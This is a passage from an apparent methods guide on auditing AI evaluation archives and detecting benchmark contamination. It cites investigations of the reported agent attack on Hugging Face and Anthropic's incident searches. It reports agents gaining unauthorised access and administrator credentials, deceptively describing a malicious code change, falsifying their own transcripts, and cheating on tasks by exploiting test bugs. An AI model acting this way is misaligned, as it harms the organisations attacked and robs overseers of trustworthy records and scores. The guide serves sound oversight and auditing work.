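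To measure the errors in its estimated times, METR ran about 139,000 tests, each time hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. These results make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times cluster and most of the hidden ones had another clock reading close by. METR therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The times read from clocks were correct to within seconds, and the estimated times to within a few minutes.

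METR warns that times near the start or end of a transcript may be wrong by hours. The rebuilt times are good enough for a chart of activity per hour, but they are much weaker evidence that one agent acted a few minutes before another.

### What rested on OpenAI's word

METR had no direct access to the systems that stored the records. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction, but an outsider usually can't detect a careful redaction. OpenAI also ran the searches that selected the files, said when it had copied the message board, and supplied the 20 exact times. METR couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

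OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This assurance doesn't cover information that METR may never have seen.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's own reconstruction of the incident and says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. METR didn't see the report before publication, so agreement between the two would be some evidence that their interpretations are right. It would be weaker evidence that the records were complete, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and also investigated its own systems.

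METR could not rule out that agents had deleted messages from the board. In the transcripts it scanned, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete entries, but METR saw none succeed. Those transcripts went up to 13 July, but OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on the computers that ran the board, and METR had no transcripts from that later break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. METR thought it unlikely that deletions had materially altered the board, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

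The tracing test can't show whether messages were deleted, because METR drew its sample from messages that were still on the board. An analyst would need to take messages that the transcripts show agents writing and look for them in the copy of the board. METR built a second list from the transcripts for another purpose, with about 110,000 entries, compared with just over 70,000 messages and files on the board. METR attributes much of the excess to duplicates and to messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, so the gap isn't evidence of deletion. An analyst would first have to remove the failed attempts and then check the remaining entries against the board.

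### Anthropic's searches for incidents

The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July 2026 and covered 141,006 evaluation runs. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The model had internet access in these runs, although it had been told that it did not, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed.

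The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic later reported that its search, which it had delegated to an AI agent to save time, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting files for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, whereas the July report had dated the earliest to April.

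Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that no others exist, although the search's broad coverage is reassuring. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, a search that finds only half of incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (1/16). The 95% lower limit on the fraction of incidents found is therefore only 47%.

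The four incidents weren't a random sample either. All of them happened in cybersecurity tests from the same company, and earlier searches had already found them. Suppose there were also six less obvious incidents. If the new search catches 99% of obvious incidents and 10% of less obvious ones, it has a 96% chance of finding all four obvious incidents and a 53% chance of finding none of the other six. If both happened, its results would look the same as Anthropic's.

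A standard method for estimating hidden cases runs into the same difficulty. If one search finds a cases, another finds b, and both find m of them, the estimated total is

a × b / m

The July review found three incidents, and the later search found the same three and one more, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would leave none undiscovered. This estimate may be too low, because the formula assumes that an incident found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other, and both searches looked for signs of internet access.

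Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much, because serious incidents are so rare. If reviewers read 3,000 and found no incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate would be about 0.1%, which still allows for about 470,000 incidents in the remaining 472 million transcripts.

A better test is for one team to plant altered transcripts in which the signs of internet access are unusual, incomplete or in another language, and for another team to run the search without knowing where they are. This measures how often the search catches the kinds of cases that were planted, but the first team may not think to plant the kind that matters. The other option is to check records of network traffic, which would show an outside connection even if the transcript had lost that part of the run. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have reviewed such records more thoroughly.

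Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR that includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had received access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Investigators with this access can look for files themselves and depend less on what others select for them.

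### When AI systems read the transcripts

METR's transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so it gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR says it couldn't feasibly have done the investigation in the available time without them. It also says that a reasonable person with enough time wouldn't have made most of the agents' mistakes.

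Some of the mistakes were about basic facts. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the agent's point of view. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The reader's summary didn't plainly describe this as deceptive. When METR asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents had approved the change.

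GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that this method would fail badly if models were scheming together. METR found no specific case of the readers lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed one. A model from another developer would be a useful second reader for catching unintentional errors, as long as people checked the disagreements against the raw transcripts.

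A tested model's own reasoning can also mislead a reader. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic ran an AI monitor over the transcript to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions with the model's reasoning included, and about 50% with it removed. Anthropic's staff had relied on the same kind of text when they wrote in their July report that the models believed they were in a simulation. They later regretted making such strong claims from the models' own statements.

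Removing the model's reasoning from a run before checking it doesn't always improve detection. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model's reasoning hadn't described the harm. An analyst should therefore have the archive's runs checked both with and without the reasoning, and investigate every run flagged in either check.

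The analyst can measure an AI reader's errors by having people label a sample of transcripts, then correct the count of flagged runs:

true rate ≈ (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a reader catches 80% of rule-breaking runs, wrongly flags 2% of the others, and flags 28 of the archive's 1,000 runs. The estimated share of rule-breaking runs is (0.028 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1%, which is ten runs. If the false-alarm rate was really 2.5%, the estimate falls to about four. For rare behaviour, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate greatly, so it is better to have people check all 28 flagged runs and use the formula only for common behaviour. Checking removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the rule-breaking runs the reader missed.

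Missed cases can also change a published score, sometimes only slightly. Anthropic reports in the changelog of its Claude Opus 4.6 system card that an improved detection system found three unintended solutions that the original system had missed on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version of the test, the improved system flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and eight answers were still correct. Marking all 11 wrong would have understated the multi-agent performance.

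### Logs outside the tested system's reach

The agents in METR's investigation often edited log files they could reach. These edits didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. Some agents had nevertheless falsified small parts of their own transcripts, and METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler cases.

It is safer to record each message at the service that runs the model and send it immediately to a separate computer, using an account that the agent can't reach. Numbering the records makes gaps visible, and an append-only log, as described earlier, makes later deletion hard to hide. The keys that protect the log must also be kept out of the agent's reach, because a signature proves little if the system under test could have made it. Axios reports that in another OpenAI test, a model found signing-key material that earlier agents had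 left behind and used it to create an administrator credential.

Even a well-protected log can contain false information if the tested system influenced what reached it. Comparing the log with a record from another source, such as network traffic, makes false information easier to detect. The tested system must also be unable to access that second record, or one break-in could compromise both.

It's too late to move the log in an old archive, but the analyst may still be able to find out where the harness wrote it. If the agents ran on the same machine with permission to change the log files, they could have edited any of the 1,000 transcripts. The model provider's billing records might then be the only evidence they couldn't have edited. Those records may contain only a time and a token count for each request, but that is enough to show that a run is missing or that a transcript stops too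 early.

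## Test questions in the training data

Even if the log is complete and unedited, and "step_40000" really did answer 356 of the 500 questions correctly, its score of 71.2% may be a poor guide to how well the model handles questions it hasn't seen. Suppose the training data included 140 of the questions with their answers, and the model can answer 60% of new questions. It would get the 140 right from memory and 216 of the other 360 by ability, for a total of 356. A log of scores would look the same if the model had seen none of the questions and could answer 71.2% of new ones.

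Benchmark contamination matters when someone treats the score in a log as evidence of the checkpoint's ability. An analyst who only wants to know whether the checkpoint produced the answers can ignore it.

### How the questions reach a model

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is as exact copies. Developers collect training text from the same websites where people publish benchmarks, and they filter out the test questions with mixed success. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose full training data is public. They found at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in the data word for word. Olmo 3's developers had reported its results on that benchmark, and have since fixed the error.

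Removing exact copies of test questions still leaves related material in the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions, and text that another model generated from them. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a differently written function that does the same thing.

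Test questions can also enter training late, when developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions or use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for correct answers. RL may give the model only the question and a reward, with no written solution.

An agent with a search tool can also find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. At the first, the search results contain web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. At the second, the agent retrieves material about the question that narrows the search. At the third, it retrieves both the question and the answer. The agent can copy the answer only at the third level. An analyst can look for all three in the archive's agent transcripts if the harness stored the search results and the pages the agent opened.

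For contamination through training, the choice of method depends on what has survived:

| What the analyst has | Method | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Overlap search | Rewritten questions |
| Training data | Canary string | Copies without the string |
| Weights or token probabilities | Membership test | Questions seen only a few times |
| Weights or token probabilities | Test-order method | Single copies; questions in a different order |
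| Ability to send prompts | Completion probe | Exposure that doesn't lead to recitation |
| Ability to send prompts | Altered or new questions | Differences in difficulty |

### Searching the training data

An overlap search looks for long runs of text that a test question shares with the training data. The GPT-3 paper used runs of 13 words, and the GPT-4 technical report used runs of 50 characters. Each match needs checking, because the benchmark and the training data may both quote the same encyclopedia article without either passage containing the answer.

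Such searches miss most rewritten questions. Spiesberger and colleagues converted the text to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. They compared the test questions with all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its earlier data, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP problem and 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. When they tried several developers' published filters on these duplicates, no filter removed more than 6.5%. All the filters combined removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

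The 76% figure for CodeForces is less certain than the one for MBPP. In a manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem, that error rate would produce at least one false duplicate for almost every problem (1 − 0.945^100 ≈ 99.7%). A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the 76% depends heavily on that second check. For MBPP, 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than such errors could explain.

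*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that tolerates small changes in wording and is fast enough for trillions of words. It lists 36 benchmark questions that only this search flagged, with a manual verdict on each.

Semantic duplicates can raise scores even on questions that have no duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on that half and to 87% on the other half. Training on rewritten versions of the puzzles raised accuracy just as much. Analysts sometimes compare a model's accuracy on the questions found in its training data with its accuracy on the rest. That comparison would have shown almost no gap here, although accuracy on both halves was inflated.

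In a more realistic test, researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR puzzles. In each of three models, accuracy on the untouched half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. They used four duplicates per question, a rate they had estimated from MBPP. Because they duplicated 125 questions, 5% of the training data resembled MuSR, which is probably a larger share than most benchmarks get. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 came from the clean model getting worse late in training.

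A canary string is a random sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. A single exact-match search can check the training data for the string. According to *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), the method fails if developers ignore the string or want the questions in their data. People also copy questions without the string, so its absence is only weak evidence that the questions are absent too.

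An analyst without the training data can ask the model to recite a benchmark's canary, a long random string placed in the benchmark's files. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) repeats a report that GPT-4's results left out BIG-bench because the model had memorised its canary. A model can't guess such a string, so reciting it is strong evidence that the string was in the training data. However, the model could have learned it from a web page about canaries that contained none of the benchmark's questions.

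### Membership tests

A membership test uses a model's token probabilities to judge whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version measures the model's average loss on the text. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, because unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Stronger versions compare the model with reference models, some of which were trained without the text.

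These tests work badly on single texts. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried them on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights that had trained on the Pile, a public text collection. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. The researchers give two reasons: the models pass over a huge dataset only a few times, so each text leaves little trace, and many texts outside the dataset closely resemble texts inside it.

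*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) reports that better tests beat guessing, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. These tests require training many reference models, which is too expensive for most analysts.

Testing many texts together is more promising. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests work on language models only in this way. A benchmark suits the approach because its questions often enter the training data together. Suppose a test has an AUC of only 0.55 on single questions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the seen and unseen questions then differ by about 0.18 standard deviations on average. Comparing 500 test questions with 500 questions that the model certainly hasn't seen gives a standard error of

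√(2/500) ≈ 0.063

The difference is 2.8 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 400 tries.

The 500 unseen questions are hard to find because they have to match the benchmark in topic, length, style and period. If they don't match, the test will detect those differences instead of whether the benchmark was in the training data. Puerto and colleagues note that many apparent successes of membership tests came from detecting such differences.

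### The test-order method

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs no unseen questions. It compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to the same questions in shuffled orders. Most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability. Training on the published file may teach a model which question follows which, and so raise the probability it assigns to that order.

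The analyst joins the questions in their published order, adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens, and repeats this for many random orders. The p-value comes from the same kind of shuffling formula as in the lineage test on weights. If the published order is more probable than all 999 random orders, then

p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 999) = 0.001

If 40 random orders were more probable than the published one, p would be 0.041. As before, the number of shuffles limits how small p can be.

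A second version removes this limit and needs less computing. It cuts the list into groups of neighbouring questions, for example 50 groups of ten, and shuffles only within each group. For every group, the analyst subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. If the model doesn't know the order, these 50 differences average about zero. If they average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 2.0, then

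t = 0.8 / (2.0 / √50) ≈ 2.8

and p is about 0.003. Oren and colleagues tested 65 files on a 7-billion-weight model in under 24 hours.

The method needs token probabilities for a text that the analyst supplies, which many commercial services don't provide. The published order must also be arbitrary. If the creators sorted the questions by topic or numbered them, any good language model will assign that order a higher probability, and the p-value is meaningless. To check for this, Oren and colleagues also ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers. It showed no bias toward the published order of the seven ordinary benchmarks they tried. They excluded 14 files of MMLU because BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, had shown such a bias there.

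To measure how many copies of a test set the method requires to detect it, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets. The method missed all three sets that appeared once and found all seven that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of 2 × 10^-11 or lower in the grouped version. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. Missing a single copy may not matter much, because earlier work they cite found that one copy barely affects scores.

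The method has no power if the developer shuffled the questions before training, if the questions came from scattered web pages, or if the model saw only paraphrases. It should also fail for most RL training, which presents questions one at a time in random order. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the questions. The method guarantees only a limit on its false positive rate.

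Oren and colleagues found little evidence of word-for-word contamination in the public models they tested. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on the science benchmark ARC (p = 0.001). They treat this result with caution because they ran 35 such tests on the seven ordinary benchmarks, and at least one p-value that low would appear by chance about 3% of the time (1 − 0.999^35).

Testing several versions of a model can help show when it was exposed to the test questions. For this reason, *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) applies the test to models before and after instruction tuning. An analyst with dated checkpoints from steps 10,000 to 50,000 could do the same. If the preference for the published order appears only at step 50,000, the finished model is contaminated, but the checkpoint labeled "step_40000" may not be.

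### Models trained to reason

Most of these detectors look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Developers now train models, often with reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer, and this training weakens the signal.

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on half the questions from six benchmarks, together with worked solutions. Its average score was 8.8 points higher than after fine-tuning without benchmark questions. A detector that uses a reference model detected the questions with an AUC of 0.89, and simple probability measures reached about 0.73.

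They then trained the contaminated model further with RL on clean questions, and every detector got worse. For one probability measure, the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.61 on average. The contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than one trained on clean data at both stages. They attribute the detectors' decline mainly to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one training step can change the model. Without clipping, the AUC fell only to 0.73. More fine-tuning on clean data, unlike RL, didn't hide the contamination.

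In another experiment, the researchers took models that could already reason and, as the last training step, fine-tuned them on half of the test questions with full reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet nearly all of the ten detectors performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half, so the two halves no longer differed. The MuSR experiments had a similar result, with scores rising on questions that weren't in the training data.

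Questions that enter through RL are also hard to find. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report average AUCs of 0.42 to 0.53 for three probability measures. Their own method, Self-Critique, prompts the model for a solution, then shows it that solution and prompts it for a different one. It compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers. Very similar patterns suggest that RL has fixed the model on one line of reasoning. Self-Critique reached average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64 on two models.

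This detector did less well when other researchers tested it. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) measured AUCs of 0.70, 0.44 and 0.42 for it on three other RL-trained models. Their own detector, also called LaRA, needs the model's weights. It removes key information from a question and compares the resulting change in the model's internal activity with the change for similar questions. On the same three models, it reached AUCs of 0.63, 0.80 and 0.54.

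Each of these AUCs comes from 30 seen and 30 unseen questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.075, so only LaRA's 0.80 and Self-Critique's 0.70 are clearly better than guessing. The AUCs may also reflect differences other than whether the model had seen the questions, because the seen questions came from each model's training set and the unseen ones all came from AIME 2026, a maths contest. On one model, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.26, well below chance, which suggests that the two groups did differ in some other way.

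Even LaRA's best result would be of limited use on the archive. LaRA caught 46% of the seen questions at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen ones. At those rates, if the model had seen 50 of the 500 questions, LaRA would flag about 23 of them and about 23 of the 450 unseen questions.

### Completion probes and new questions

A completion probe gives the model the beginning of a test question and checks whether it can supply the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular maths benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems.

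The two controls make this result convincing. Llama's low score shows that the endings are hard to guess, and both models completed 0% of the problems on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark. The cut-off also matters, since both LiveMathBench scores rose to 5% when the models were given 80% of the text, presumably because some short endings are easy to guess.

A probe like this finds only text that the model can recite. A model trained on paraphrases of the test questions may fail to complete any of them and still have an inflated score.

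Another check is to change the questions so that a remembered answer becomes wrong, for example by changing the numbers in a maths problem or the order of multiple-choice options. A model that keeps giving the old answer has probably memorised it. A lower score alone is weaker evidence, because the new numbers can make a problem harder for any model.

An analyst can avoid the old questions by writing an equivalent test. If "step_40000" gets 300 of 500 new questions right, its score falls from 71.2% to 60%. The drop of 11.2 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 17 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the new test may be harder. To check, the analyst can run both tests on models known to be older than both tests. If those models lose 4 points on average, about 7 points of the drop remain unexplained.

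New questions that are too similar to the old ones may not reveal paraphrased contamination, since training on half of MuSR also raised scores on the other half. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend adding a different benchmark from the same field where the model scores well above chance. This can also fail, because in their experiments training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, another Python benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

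Other researchers had improved Qwen's maths scores with RL even when they gave the rewards at random. To investigate why, Wu and colleagues automatically generated new problems, using random arithmetic expressions of any length. On these problems, correct rewards reliably improved the model's performance, but random rewards did not. The earlier gains on MATH-500 had probably come from making the model better at recalling problems it had already seen.

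### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model writes a change to the code, and the change counts as working if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults in the benchmark, and an analyst with old logs has to treat them differently.

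The first fault is in the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task didn't require. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. In one case the original change had fixed three problems, and the description covers only one of them.
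- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, which o3 usually solved. Auditing failed problems is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because those tests let wrong answers pass.

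The second fault is the models' exposure to the test problems in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns to try to draw out details they shouldn't know. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and fix when given only its identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2, given a hint about a missing username, produced the correct new condition, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, although the model put the check a few lines too early.

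These examples are good evidence that each model was trained on some of the material. They don't show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI doesn't report what share of the problems each model recalled. GPT-5 also had access to the solutions while it asked the questions, so OpenAI used a second judge to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

Exposure to test questions raises a model's score, and it can do so by helping the model pass faulty tests that would otherwise lower the score. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a statement that a required parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django. That could be ordinary knowledge of Django's history, which an experienced developer might also have, so it doesn't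 prove that the model had seen the benchmark.

An analyst with stored code changes can repair the faulty tests and re-score the log, or report the 82 problems separately if their identifiers are available. Neither step corrects for the model's exposure to the problems during training. Correcting for that requires running the model on new problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. It later reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too. Better models, exposure or both could explain the rise, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

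### When the model is supposed to be older than the test

The most convenient argument against contamination is that the model finished training before the benchmark existed, and it is a strong argument when the dates are known. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of the text of problems from the AIME contest. The model completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from the 2025 contest, which took place after the model's release.

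The argument needs the last date on which anyone changed the weights, including through undeclared training after the file left the developer. An archive without a custody record often lacks that date. A file's date may show only when someone copied it. A published "knowledge cutoff" usually describes the main body of training text, but test questions can enter later through fine-tuning or RL, as the ZebraLogic puzzles did in Olmo 3.

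A model released before a benchmark may still have trained on its answers. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but the bug reports and fixes it uses were already public, some of them for years. A model from early 2024 could easily have trained on those fixes, though not on the Verified files themselves.

Testing the model on dated events can show that its training data extends to at least a certain date, but can't rule out later training. If "step_40000" reliably describes events from June 2024, its training data must include material from that month or later. If it can't describe anything that happened after 2023, somebody could still have fine-tuned it in 2025 on maths problems that mention no events.

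A digest that predates the test questions is much better evidence that the checkpoint wasn't trained on them. If a trusted timestamp shows that the checkpoint's digest existed in May 2024, and the benchmark's creators wrote new questions in August, its training data can't have included those questions. An agent running on the checkpoint could still have found the answers online during a later test.

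## Drawing results from partly verified records

By this point the analyst may have weights that match a 2024 copy, 500 answers that mostly fit those weights, and 1,000 agent runs, some of which nobody can check. A report on the archive still has to give numbers. Readers can use them if they know which records each number is based on and how much it could change if the unchecked records are wrong.

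### One entry for each record

A simple way to pass this on is a separate entry for each group of records. With invented results, the entries for the example archive might look like this:

| Record | Check and result | Compared with | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files of "step_40000" | Digests match | An outsider's clone of the repository from May 2024 | Changes before May 2024; whether the step number is right |
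| Chat template | Could not check; nothing odd on reading | Nothing | Whether the developer wrote it |
| 500 answers | Token probabilities fit | "step_40000" | Whether someone replaced a few answers; whether the developer ran the test more than once |
| 930 agent runs | Times and token counts match; re-scoring confirms the outcomes | The model provider's billing records | Edits that left the token counts and outcomes unchanged |
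| 70 agent runs | Could not check | Nothing; the billing records and final outputs are gone | Whether the logged outcomes are true |

The third column needs a date and a source, because some matches are much stronger evidence than others. "Could not check" also has to stay separate from "passed", or readers will probably count the chat template among the files that passed.

A single trust score doesn't show which conclusions a log can support. Suppose an auditor gives a log up to 25 points each for integrity, authenticity, completeness and correct scores. Log A loses 25 points because nobody knows how many runs are missing. Log B loses 25 because someone edited the scores, but every raw output survives. Both logs get 75. An analyst can use log A to show that an agent did something at least once, but not how often. With log B, the analyst can re-score the raw outputs and get a sound success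 rate.

If a report needs grades, it makes more sense to grade each conclusion, because the same 70 runs may barely affect one claim but determine whether another holds.

### Bounds on the success rate

The log records 600 successes in 1,000 agent runs. The analyst can't verify 70 of those runs, 50 of which are logged as successes. Excluding them leaves 550 successes in 930 verified runs, or 59.1%.

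For the full set, the analyst can work out the two extremes. If all 70 unverifiable runs really failed, the success rate was 550/1,000, or 55.0%. If all 70 succeeded, it was 620/1,000, or 62.0%. With s verified successes, u unverifiable runs and N runs in total, the limits are

s/N and (s + u)/N

The two bounds are always u/N apart, which is 7 percentage points here. Statisticians call them worst-case bounds because they require no assumptions about the unverifiable runs. They do require the other 930 outcomes to be right and the set to contain all the runs.

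Every rate in this range supports the conclusions that more than half of the runs succeeded and that the agent did better than a rival with a known rate of 54%. The claim that at least 60% succeeded holds for only part of the range, even though the log gives a rate of exactly 60%. If the rival's log also has unverifiable runs and its range is 52% to 56%, the two ranges overlap, and the logs don't show which agent did better.

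If a claim fails in only part of the range, the analyst can calculate how many records would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. A success rate of at least 58% requires 580 successes, so at least 30 of the 70 unverifiable runs must have succeeded, and the log lists 50 of them as successes. If the logged failures are correct, the claim is false only if more than 20 of those 50 entries are wrong. Readers can then judge whether that many wrong entries are plausible.

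If we assume that nobody had a reason to record a success as a failure, the 20 logged failures can be accepted, the upper limit falls to 60.0%, and the range narrows to 55.0% to 60.0%. The report should give both ranges, because a bug in the scorer could also have recorded successes as failures.

Applying the 59.1% figure to the full set also assumes that the 70 unverifiable runs went about as well as the others. The log gives some reason to doubt this, because it shows a 71.4% success rate for the unverifiable runs. If the two groups had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur only about once in 23 cases. Someone may have inflated the scores, or the missing billing records may come from a week when the agent had easier tasks. In either case, dropping the 70 runs isn't a neutral choice.

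The bounds describe only these 1,000 runs. To estimate how the agent would do on further runs of the same kind, the analyst has to add sampling error, about 3 points at each end, which gives a range of roughly 52% to 65%. The range is wider if many of the runs were repeated attempts at the same tasks.

### An unknown number of missing runs

The 70 doubtful runs at least have a known number. If M further runs are missing from the archive altogether, the limits become

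550/(1,000 + M) and (620 + M)/(1,000 + M)

With 200 missing runs, the success rate could be anywhere from 45.8% to 68.3%. With no limit on M, the number of missing runs, it could be almost anywhere from 0% to 100%, and further work on the surviving files won't narrow that range.

The analyst therefore needs an assumption about M, preferably one supported by evidence. The claim that more than half the runs succeeded holds as long as fewer than 100 are missing. The analyst could check whether that is likely by estimating the archive's coverage from an outside list of runs, such as a cluster's schedule. If the archive contains at least 95% of all runs, at most 52 are missing, and the range is 52.3% to 63.9%. If the coverage estimate comes from a sample, the analyst should use the lower end of its confidence interval.

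The analyst could instead assume that the missing runs disappeared at random, unless the person who deleted them could have seen the scores.

### Three results from one set of runs

A case from June 2026 shows how much the treatment of doubtful runs can matter. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

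METR then calculated the result in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest because of the way METR turns success rates into a time. It fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

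1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 0.6, about the value implied by METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks, h is about 11 hours. If it succeeds on 75% of them, h is about 100 hours. Reclassifying a modest number of runs on long tasks can therefore change the result enormously. METR's longest tasks take no more than 30 hours, so the two higher estimates also extend the curve far beyond the data.

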